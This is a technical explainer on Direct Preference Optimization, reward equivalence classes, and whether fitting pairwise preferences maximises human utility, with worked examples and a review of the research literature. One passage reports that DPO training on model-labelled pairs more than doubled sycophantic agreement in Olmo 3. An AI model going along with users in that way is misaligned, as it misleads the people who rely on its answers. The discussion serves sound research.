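# Does fitting preference likelihoods maximise human utility? DPO, reward equivalence classes and the limits of pairwise comparisons

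## Preference fitting and the meanings of human utility

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Training then adjusts the language model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under a simple statistical model of how people choose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and more laborious procedure. Both belong to post-training, which turns a network that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

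A model can fit people's choices closely and still fail to give them what they value. The size of that gap depends a good deal on the definition of value, and researchers have used at least five.

### From one choice to a training loss

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The model writes two responses. One recommends blotting and cold water, and the other recommends hot water and bleach, which would ruin the wool. An annotator, whom the developers pay to compare responses, picks the first. The record contains the prompt x, the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l, where w and l stand for winner and loser. It doesn't include how much better the first response was, or whether both were poor.

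A language model can be treated as a *policy*, π(y|x), which gives the probability of each possible response y to a prompt x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference training. Developers have usually already trained it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A *reward function*, r(x,y), gives a numerical score for how good response y is for prompt x.

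Nobody observes r directly. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, links it to the recorded choices. Under this model, the annotator picks y1 over y2 with probability σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

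The *preference likelihood* is the probability that a fitted model gives to the choices the annotators made. Developers minimise its negative logarithm, a loss that sums one term for each pair. The wool pair adds 0.05 to the loss if the fitted rewards put the cold-water answer 3 points ahead, and 3.05 if they put the bleach answer 3 points ahead.

RLHF uses this loss in the first of two stages. Developers train a *reward model*, a separate network that scores responses, to predict the annotators' choices. Then comes reinforcement learning: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. Training on the score alone can push a policy towards strange or ungrammatical text that happens to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The second stage maximises

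average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that the new policy writes, and the penalty is this divergence multiplied by β, the KL weight. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, with rewards of 2 and 1, which the reference policy writes equally often. A policy that writes the better one 90% of the time raises the average reward by 0.4 and has a KL divergence of 0.37. The penalty cancels nearly all of the gain when β = 1, and less than a tenth of it when β = 0.1.

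Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. The best policy for the penalised objective has a known form, which lets one write the reward in terms of the policy itself and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss for a single pair becomes

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an *implied reward*, which is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, so both implied rewards are zero and the loss on the pair is 0.693, which corresponds to giving the annotator's choice a 50% probability. Suppose training doubles the probability of the cold-water answer and halves that of the bleach answer. With β = 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.626. The ratio between the two probabilities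 has to change by a factor of about 22,000 to predict the annotator's choice with 73% confidence. Changes this large are possible because the probability of a whole response is a product over all its tokens (words or pieces of words), often hundreds of them, so small changes to each one compound.

DPO is attractive in practice because it needs to hold only two models in memory at once, while RLHF needs four, according to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. In their assessment, however, DPO copes worse than RLHF with noisy labels and with prompts unlike those in the training data.

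### What the two sides claim

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding a *prompt-specific shift* f(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x therefore leaves the predicted choices unchanged, even if the shift is 100 points for one prompt and minus 7 for another. Reward functions that differ only by such a shift form a *reward equivalence class*.

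Rafailov and colleagues argue that recovering any reward function in the right equivalence class is enough, because they all predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that maximising preference likelihood does not necessarily maximise human utility, because reward functions in the same class can assign different subjective values to the same response. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each individual response.

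These two sentences are compatible because the first is about which policy scores highest under a penalised objective, while the second is about how much a response is worth to the person who reads it. People can accept both and still disagree about whether that worth matters for training. In much of the argument over DPO, critics similarly answer a proof about one meaning of utility with an objection about another.

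### Five things called human utility

The narrowest meaning of human utility is the *latent reward*, the r that the Bradley-Terry model uses to explain choices. A gap of 1 in r means that the odds of choosing the better response are e to 1, so r reflects how predictably people choose as well as how much they care. Let u be what a person cares about and κ the *choice sharpness*, meaning how reliably that person picks the option with higher utility. If the person chooses response 1 over response 2 with probability σ(κ(u1 − u2)), then a utility gap of 2 with κ = 0.5 and a gap of 1 with κ = 1 both give 73%, because the fit recovers only the product of κ and the utility gap.

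The *expected utility* of a policy is its average utility over the prompts that users send and the responses it writes. Computing it requires *cardinal* information, which measures how much better one option is than another, while *ordinal* information only ranks them. For example, one policy might always write a decent answer worth 5, while another writes an answer worth 7 nine times in ten and a harmful one otherwise. If the harmful answer is worth −5, the second policy averages 5.8 and is better. If it is worth −20, the second policy averages 4.3 and is worse. The three answers rank the same in both cases, and an annotator who never errs would choose the second policy's answer nine times in ten in both. Neither DPO nor RLHF maximises expected utility alone, because the KL term means that the optimal policy may give up some expected utility to stay near the reference policy.

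*Prospect-theoretic value* comes from psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss against some *reference point*, z0, and that losses weigh more than equal gains. In their 1992 formula, a gain of size d has value d^0.88 and a loss of the same size has value −2.25 × d^0.88, where 0.88 and 2.25 are medians across individuals. Winning $10 is then worth 7.6 and losing $10 is worth −17.1, so a fair coin toss for $10 has a value of about −4.7, and most people would turn it down. The full theory also has a rule for how people distort probabilities, but Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out on the ground that users never see the probabilities of a model's responses. For language models, they replace the dollars with the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). They argue that DPO already attributes a value function of roughly this kind to people, with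 the rejected response as its reference point, but that this function is the wrong one. A prompt-specific shift can change these values without changing any choice between responses. If every outcome rises by 10 while the reference point stays fixed, a loss of 5 becomes a gain of 5.

The discussion so far has assumed a single person, but preference datasets pool many people's choices, and "human utility" can also mean the average utility across people. Suppose six of ten annotators mildly prefer response A, by 1 unit each, and four strongly prefer B, by 5 units each. The average favours B. If all ten choose according to their preferences, however, A wins 60% of the pooled comparisons, and a single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to them puts A ahead by 0.4. Averaging also requires putting different people's utilities on a common scale. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether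 this is possible, and no choice of training loss resolves that disagreement.

The last meaning is *welfare*, or how well things go for a person, whatever they chose. An annotator who has never washed wool may well prefer the bleach answer, particularly if it is longer and more confident. Choices can be a poor guide to welfare because the chooser has false beliefs, enjoys flattery, reads only the opening lines, or won't have to live with the result. Bradley-Terry allows only for errors that favour neither side and become rarer as the reward gap widens. A mistake that most annotators share is therefore fitted as if it were a preference, and adding more annotators of the same kind only makes the estimate more precise. For the other four meanings, one can at least ask which further assumptions about choice would close the gap between the fitted reward and utility, but learning about welfare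 requires evidence other than the choices themselves.

### Citations and present use

The DPO paper is among the most cited in its field. Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024) found 2,025 citations of it on Semantic Scholar on 20 November 2024. They also ranked 127,127 papers posted between January 2023 and September 2024 by how far each one's citation count exceeded those of papers from the same week. DPO came seventh, up from fourteenth in their January 2024 edition. The KTO paper is not among the forty they list. The March 2026 edition of a commercial ranking by Paper Digest placed the DPO paper second among papers from the 2023 NeurIPS conference. These counts probably measure use of the algorithm more than agreement with the argument about equivalence classes, since people can use the algorithm without having read the argument.

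According to *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, modern training recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models, because the developers of the most capable systems publish little about how they train them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI that go through those three stages in that order. It credits the DPO stage with reasoning ability that fine-tuning alone did not produce, and with preparing the model for reinforcement learning. These uses go well beyond DPO's original purpose, which was to match annotators' preferences.

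*Ministral 3* (2026) uses online DPO, which trains on newly generated responses rather than a fixed dataset. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model ranks them, so the method brings back the reward model that DPO was meant to remove. Mistral also changed the loss to weight each response by the probability that it is preferred, whereas standard DPO simply treats one as the winner and the other as the loser. The weighting keeps some information about the strength of the preference.

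*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) went further in replacing people. To train these Swiss public-sector models, the team took the prompts from an Olmo 3 preference dataset and discarded its responses and labels. A pool of 24 models wrote new responses, and a large Qwen model scored each from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the highest average became the chosen one and the response with the lowest became the rejected one, which gave 245,898 pairs. Pairing discards the size of the difference in scores, so the loss treats a gap of three points the same as a gap of half a point. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs and then on online ones, because online training alone had left it with short, brittle answers. The 8-billion-parameter model had online training only. Average scores on the team's development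 benchmarks rose from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger model and from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller, with gains across knowledge, mathematics, chat and tool use. These results are good evidence that the loss works as a training tool, but hardly any evidence about human utility in any of the five senses, since a Qwen model supplied the preferences.

Some of the DPO pairs used to train Olmo 3 involve no judgement of the two responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 pairs, the chosen response is the one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected response is the one from a model about a fiftieth of that size. A GPT judge picked the winners in another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more cover conversations of several turns. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going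 along with what a user says) more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the large-against-small pairs alone. No annotator made the choices, so nobody misjudged their own welfare. But the policy still learned a habit that few users would endorse on reflection, from pairs whose labels recorded only which model had written which answer.

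## How DPO turns reward fitting into policy fitting

RLHF fits a reward model to people's choices and then searches for the policy that maximises the modelled reward minus a KL penalty. DPO can skip the search because, for any reward function, there is a formula for the best policy under this objective, and the formula can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy.

### The best policy for a known reward

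Take a single prompt x, and suppose a developer knows the reward of every possible response. The average reward and the KL penalty are both averages over responses that the policy writes, so they combine into one:

average over y from π of [ r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ].

To find the maximum, define two new quantities. The *partition function* is a sum over every response the model could write,

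Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

and the candidate for the best policy is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, so π\* is a genuine policy. Solving its definition for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the only policy that maximises the objective. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through the same algebra line by line. The formula for π\* is older than DPO. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes π\* as the reference policy "tilted by exponentiated reward". This means that each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that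 grows with its reward, and the results are then rescaled.

Suppose the model can give only three answers to the question about red wine on a wool jumper. Bleach has a reward of 0, a trip to the dry cleaner has 1, and blotting with cold water has 2. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and Z(x) is their average, 3.70. The optimal policy therefore gives bleach a probability of 0.09, the dry cleaner 0.24 and cold water 0.67.

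This policy has an average reward of 1.58 and a KL divergence of 0.27, so its objective value is 1.31, which equals β log Z(x). A policy that always recommended cold water would earn the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be 1.10, leaving 0.90, which is less than the 1.00 from not training at all. With β = 1, the best policy under this objective still recommends something that would ruin the jumper about one time in eleven. With β = 0.1 it would recommend cold water more than 99.99% of the time, and with β = 10 only 37% of the time.

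### From the optimum to the loss

The formula for π\* is of little direct use for a real language model, because nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues get round this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

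The first term on the right is the implied reward of the optimal policy. The second is just as hard to compute as before, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the second term cancels:

r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) = β log(π\*(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)) − β log(π\*(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x)).

In the jumper example, the implied reward is log(0.665/0.333) = 0.69 for cold water and log(0.090/0.333) = −1.31 for bleach. The difference is 2, the same as in the original rewards, which predicts that annotators will choose cold water over bleach 88% of the time.

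So far the reward was known and π\* followed from it, but DPO treats the reward as unknown. It replaces π\* with the trainable policy, which gives the loss in the previous section, and adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Mathematically, this still fits a reward model, except that the reward has to take the form β log(π/π_ref). The network is already the best policy under the fitted reward, so no separate search for that policy is needed. Lambert remarks that people often think of DPO as training a policy instead of a reward model, when it does both at once.

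Z(x) also cancels when annotators rank several responses. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response, and Z(x) cancels in the probability of each choice. It would not cancel if annotators scored responses one at a time or compared answers to different prompts.

One can also read the result as a statement about probabilities. Let p be the probability that an annotator chooses y1 over y2. If the fit is perfect, then

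π(y1|x)/π(y2|x) = [π_ref(y1|x)/π_ref(y2|x)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

The trained model's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this for both DPO and perfectly optimised RLHF. If annotators choose y1 73% of the time, their odds are 2.72 to 1. With β = 0.1, those odds are raised to the tenth power, which gives the factor of 22,000 mentioned in the previous section, so a 73% majority among annotators can become near-certainty in the model.

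### What a training step does

Write r̂ for the implied reward of the policy at the current stage of training. For one pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters is

−β × w × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)], where w = σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)).

This follows from the chain rule, since the derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u). Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so each step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down. The weight w sets the strength of the push. It is the probability that the current fit assigns to the choice the annotator did not make. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.05 once the chosen response is ahead by 3 in implied reward, and rises to 0.95 if the rejected one is ahead by 3. (The derivation in the appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* swaps the two responses, which reverses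 the weight. The main text has it the right way round.)

The weight also determines where training stops. Suppose 73% of annotators choose cold water over the dry cleaner. When the fitted probability is also 73%, each majority choice has a weight of 0.27 and each minority choice has a weight of 0.73. The two sides then cancel (0.73 × 0.27 each), so the pair has no further effect on average. If all the recorded choices agree, nothing offsets them, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

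Since the reference policy is fixed, it enters the gradient only through w. Dropping the weight therefore removes everything that ties the model to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues tested a similar baseline, unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when".

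Even with the weight, the loss constrains only the gap between the two responses. Both can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further, which Lambert describes as common in practice. The lost probability has to go to other responses, including ones no annotator has seen.

### Why one reward from each class is enough

Rafailov and colleagues prove that requiring the reward to have the form β log(π/π_ref) doesn't rule out the reward that best explains people's choices. Their proof has three steps, which rely on a definition.

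Definition 1 is that of the reward equivalence class: two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a prompt-specific shift f(x).

Lemma 1 states that equivalent reward functions predict the same choices, since f(x) cancels in the difference. The converse is also true, and DPO's guarantee depends on it. Because the logistic function is strictly increasing, two reward functions that give the same choice probability for every pair of responses must also give the same reward difference for every pair, so they can differ only by a function of the prompt. Unlimited Bradley-Terry data therefore identify the equivalence class but can't distinguish between its members.

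By Lemma 2, equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies each term π_ref exp(r/β) and the sum of those terms, Z(x), by exp(f(x)/β). Each answer's optimal probability is its term divided by Z(x), so it doesn't change. If the three answers about the jumper had rewards of 10, 11 and 12, each term and Z(x) would be about 22,000 times larger, but the optimal probabilities would still be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

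Every equivalence class contains a reward function of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π (Theorem 1). The theorem's "mild assumptions" are that β is positive and that the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. The proof starts with any reward r in the class and subtracts β log Z(x), which keeps the reward in the class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. By the reward formula in the previous subsection, the result equals β log(π\*/π_ref), which has the required form. DPO's form of reward can therefore express any pattern of Bradley-Terry choices.

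Rafailov and colleagues call the subtraction of β log Z(x) a projection. In the example, β log Z(x) is 1.31, so the projection turns rewards of 0, 1 and 2 into −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. If the rewards are 10, 11 and 12, β log Z(x) is 11.31 and the projection gives the same three numbers. It maps every reward function in a class to the same member, which is the only one with the required form. If r and r + f both had this form, with policies π and π′, then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0.

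DPO picks the member of the equivalence class for which Z(x) = 1 on every prompt. For that member, the best achievable value of the penalised objective is zero, however good or bad the available responses are. Setting Z(x) = 1 also means that the implied rewards, averaged over the reference policy's responses, cannot exceed zero. In the example they average −0.31. An implied reward of −0.31 for the dry cleaner therefore means only that training made that answer less probable, and it could still be excellent advice.

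The shift does not affect the optimal policy, but a large one adds noise to the gradients that reinforcement learning algorithms estimate from sampled responses. RLHF developers correct for this with a second network that predicts the expected reward, or by subtracting the score of a human-written response, but DPO needs neither correction.

### What the guarantee assumes

Together, these results show that the choices identify an equivalence class of reward functions, that every function in the class has the same optimal policy, and that the DPO loss is lowest at that policy. The argument depends on five assumptions.

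- Annotators choose according to Bradley-Terry, with some latent reward r. If they choose in some other way, DPO still fits a reward, but the reward gaps need not correspond to anything people care about.
- The comparisons cover every response that matters. They needn't include every pair, because gaps add up: comparing bleach with the dry cleaner and the dry cleaner with cold water settles the gap between bleach and cold water. But the data place no limit on responses that never appear. A lemma in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that a policy can match π\* on the covered responses, behave arbitrarily on the rest, and still minimise the loss. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO needs a stronger form of coverage than RLHF does.
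- The data are unlimited, so that the share of annotators who choose each response equals the true probability.
- The network can represent π\*. Theorem 1 says that a suitable policy exists, but the policy may be any table of probabilities at all, and a network with a finite number of parameters can represent only some of them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO otherwise settles on the closest reward the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data.
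- Training actually reaches the minimum of the loss.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for the further condition that the optimal policy must give the preferred response the higher probability. The derivation above does not use this condition, because the reward gap equals the difference in implied rewards for any reference policy with positive probabilities, including one that strongly favours bleach. Their condition concerns whether people would want the optimal policy, not whether DPO finds it.

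If all five assumptions hold, DPO maximises the average latent reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that under such conditions DPO and RLHF both reach this maximum, provided that RLHF's reward model can also represent the latent reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* tested how well DPO does on this objective when the reward is known. The task was to continue the opening words of film reviews so that the reviews came out positive, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The experiment sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, used the classifier to pick the winner of every pair, and trained GPT-2-large, a small model even then, with several methods. DPO earned the highest average reward at every level of KL divergence. It did better than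 PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

In that last comparison, PPO had no reward-fitting error, so its shortfall must have come from the search for a policy. The data didn't satisfy Bradley-Terry, because the classifier always picked the more positive text, while Bradley-Terry annotators sometimes pick the worse one. The experiment suggests that DPO works well as an optimiser, at least on a small and simple task. However, Lambert reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better in several later comparisons.

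Results with different values of β suggest that the assumptions fail in ordinary use. If DPO found the exact optimum, a smaller β could only raise the average latent reward. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on pairs scored by GPT-4, then had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with its own. The model based on Mistral 7B scored 7.6 before DPO, 14.0 with β = 0.1 and 16.3 with β = 0.01, but fell to 12.4 with β = 0.005. The other model, Tulu 2, did best with β = 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. GPT-4 supplied both the training preferences and the final judgement, so a change in what counted as good is unlikely to explain these declines. Gaps in the data or imperfect training are more plausible explanations.

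## Reward functions that share an optimal policy

The optimal policy is usually not enough to identify the reward function behind it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent whose user likes place A best, then B, then C. If the agent wrongly learns that C is better than B, it still goes to A, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. If A then becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

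The KL penalty makes the optimal policy much more informative about the rewards. In the jumper example, anyone who knows β and the reference policy can recover the exact gaps between the rewards from the optimal probabilities, but not their absolute level. If they don't know β, they can't recover the scale either, because rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with β = 10 lead to the same policy as 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1.

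The missing level matters for only a few uses of the reward. Some uses need only the order of the responses, and others need the size of the gaps between their rewards.

### Four ways to change a reward

Besides the prompt-specific shift, other changes to the reward function matter here. Positive scaling multiplies all rewards, on all prompts, by the same positive number a. An increasing transformation replaces each reward r with g(r), where g is any function that preserves the order of rewards, such as cubing.

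Potential shaping is a technique from reinforcement learning, where an agent moves between *states* and can earn a reward at each move. It assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to each move's reward the potential of the new state minus that of the old one. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. The result let engineers add bonuses, such as one for getting closer to a goal, without teaching the agent to collect bonuses instead of finishing the task. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each move adds a token.

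The table shows what each transformation preserves. "No" means that the transformation can change the item, but doesn't have to. The ranking of policies assumes that they all face the same distribution of prompts.

| Transformation | Bradley-Terry probabilities | KL-penalised optimum | Best response to each prompt | Ranking of policies by expected reward | Which of two responses to different prompts scores higher |
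|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-specific shift, r + f(x) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Positive scaling, a·r | No | Only if β grows by the same factor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing transformation, g(r) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Potential shaping, summed over a complete response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Doubling the jumper rewards to 0, 2 and 4 raises the predicted share of annotators who choose cold water over bleach from 88% to 98%. With β = 1, it also raises the optimal policy's probability of cold water from 0.67 to 0.87. If the developer doubles β too, the optimal policy returns to the original, but the predicted share stays at 98%.

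Cubing the rewards turns 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 8. Cold water is still best and bleach is still worst, but cubing can change which of two policies has the higher expected reward. A policy that always recommends the dry cleaner has an expected reward of 1 both before and after cubing. A policy that recommends cold water 40% of the time and bleach otherwise goes from 0.8 to 3.2.

The last column compares reward levels across prompts, such as whether an answer about wool scores higher than an answer about tax. Prompt-specific shifts can change these comparisons, but not comparisons of gains. If training raises the average reward by 2 on wool and by 1 on tax, it still does so after any such shift, because the shift is the same before and after training.

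### From tokens to whole responses

The first and last rows of the table match because potential shaping, added up over a complete response, is a prompt-specific shift. Let s_0 be the prompt, s_T the finished response, and s_1, s_2 and so on the stages in between. The total that shaping adds is

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. A finished response has a potential of zero by convention, so the only remaining term is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the prompt.

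Suppose the prompt has a potential of 4 and a three-token response passes through states with potentials of 7 and −2 before it ends. Shaping adds 3, −9 and 2 to the three rewards, for a total of −4. If another response to the same prompt passes through potentials of 1 and 100, shaping adds −3, 99 and −100, and the total is again −4.

Without the convention about finished responses, each response could have its own potential, so shaping could add any number to any response and make bleach the best answer. Giving all finished responses the same nonzero potential doesn't change their ranking as long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones, which is the usual practice in RLHF. With a discount factor γ below 1, later rewards count for less, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total added by shaping as γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), which depends on the length T. If γ = 0.99 and every finished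 response has a potential of 10, the first term adds 3.7 to a 100-token response but only 1.3 to a 200-token one, so shaping favours short answers.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use potential shaping to extend DPO's equivalence class from whole responses to single tokens. They show that if a policy is optimal for some token-level reward r, the implied reward of a token a written in state s_t is

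β log[π(a|s_t)/π_ref(a|s_t)] = r(s_t, a) + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

where V(s) is the best value of the penalised objective that the model can still achieve from state s. DPO thus represents a shaped reward, with V as the potential. Over a whole response the V terms cancel down to −V(s_0), and V(s_0) is β log Z(x), the same quantity that the projection in the previous section subtracts. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

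To test whether these token rewards identify mistakes, Rafailov, Hejna and their co-authors trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and "entry level" to "management". The implied rewards changed at the tokens with the two errors and hardly at all elsewhere. They acknowledge that this is only an illustration. Annotators had compared complete summaries, so their choices constrain the total reward for each summary but not how it is divided among the tokens. A different potential would divide the same total differently and predict the same choices.

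### How much the choices can identify

Gleave and colleagues define two reward functions as equivalent if positive scaling and potential shaping can transform one into the other. Equivalent functions have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, whatever the starting states and transition rules. Their class is larger than DPO's because it includes scaling, which doesn't change the optimal policies when there is no KL penalty to weigh against the reward.

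Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any transformation outside this class may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. For a language model, one knows that writing a token always just adds it to the text, so any increasing transformation of whole-response rewards also leaves the best response unchanged. This fails only when the objective also includes something else, such as a KL penalty or an average over several possible outcomes.

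In practice, two reward models are almost never exactly equivalent, so Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, a distance that measures how far apart they are. EPIC replaces each reward function with a standard version in which any shaping has cancelled out. It then computes the correlation ρ between these versions over a chosen set of moves and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1. For whole responses, the analogous step would be to subtract each prompt's average reward before computing the correlation.

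They also proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much reward one can lose by optimising the wrong function. But the bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so it is useless when γ = 1, as is normal for language models. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that EPIC gives no such guarantee for arbitrary pairs of policies, only for optimal ones, and proposes distances that guarantee it for both.

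*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the most general treatment. A reward function is *partially identifiable* if even unlimited data narrow it down only to a set of candidates. That is a problem for a given use only if the candidates lead to different results. DPO's two lemmas fit this pattern, because the preference choices don't determine f(x) and the optimal policy under the penalty doesn't depend on it.

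Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions remain possible given several kinds of data. They prove that Bradley-Terry choices between complete trajectories identify the reward up to potential shaping in which every starting state has the same potential. Rewards for moves that can never happen also remain undetermined, here and in the results below. A complete trajectory is equivalent to a prompt with its finished response, so for language models this result would leave a single constant for all prompts instead of a separate f(x) for each.

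The theorem allows comparisons between trajectories with different starting states, whereas DPO's annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. The freedom in f(x) therefore comes from how developers collect the data, not from a limit on what choices can reveal in principle. If annotators also judged whether the answer about wool is better than the answer about tax, and their choices followed Bradley-Terry, enough of these judgements would fix the reward levels for the two prompts relative to each other. It's less clear that people could make such judgements consistently, or that they would all mean the same thing by "better".

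Comparing unfinished responses would identify still more about the reward. Two fragments can end in states with different potentials, so Φ(s_T) no longer cancels. If annotators can compare fragments of any length, including a single move against no move, their choices determine the reward of every possible move, with no free constant.

Annotators who never made mistakes would reveal less about the reward function, because their choices would show only how the responses rank. Under Bradley-Terry, the frequency of mistakes also measures the gaps in reward between responses. Skalse and colleagues warn that this measurement relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Another way to measure the gaps is to let people choose between gambles over trajectories, such as a certain recommendation of dry cleaning or a coin toss between cold water and bleach. These choices determine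 the reward function only up to a positive scale factor and potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential.

They also prove a more worrying result for learners that face a new environment. If the same action can have several outcomes, many kinds of data identify only the average reward over those outcomes. When the probabilities of the outcomes change, the learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong. That can't happen while a model only adds tokens to its own answer, but it could happen to an agent that uses tools or talks to users who respond differently from those in training. A later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses the distances from *STARC* to measure how far apart the remaining candidate reward functions are, not just whether they are equivalent.

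Adding a prompt-specific shift f(x) to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged even without a reference policy. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive the basic form of SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for policies that spread their probability widely. The optimal policy is then exp(r/α)/Z(x), where α is the weight of the bonus, and f(x) cancels as before.

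### Why a shift cannot change the ranking of policies

Critics of DPO object that a reward equivalence class can hide differences in utility. The main reply is that rewards in the same class differ only by a term f(x), which depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect any choice between policies that face the same prompts.

The proof takes two lines. Let d(x) be the share of prompts that are x. The expected reward of a policy is

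J_r(π) = Σ_x d(x) Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y).

The probabilities π(y|x) add up to 1 for each prompt, so replacing r with r + f gives

J_(r+f)(π) = J_r(π) + Σ_x d(x) f(x).

The added term doesn't contain π. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, and both the ranking of policies and the differences between them stay as they were. (The sum has to be finite, which it always is for a finite set of prompts.)

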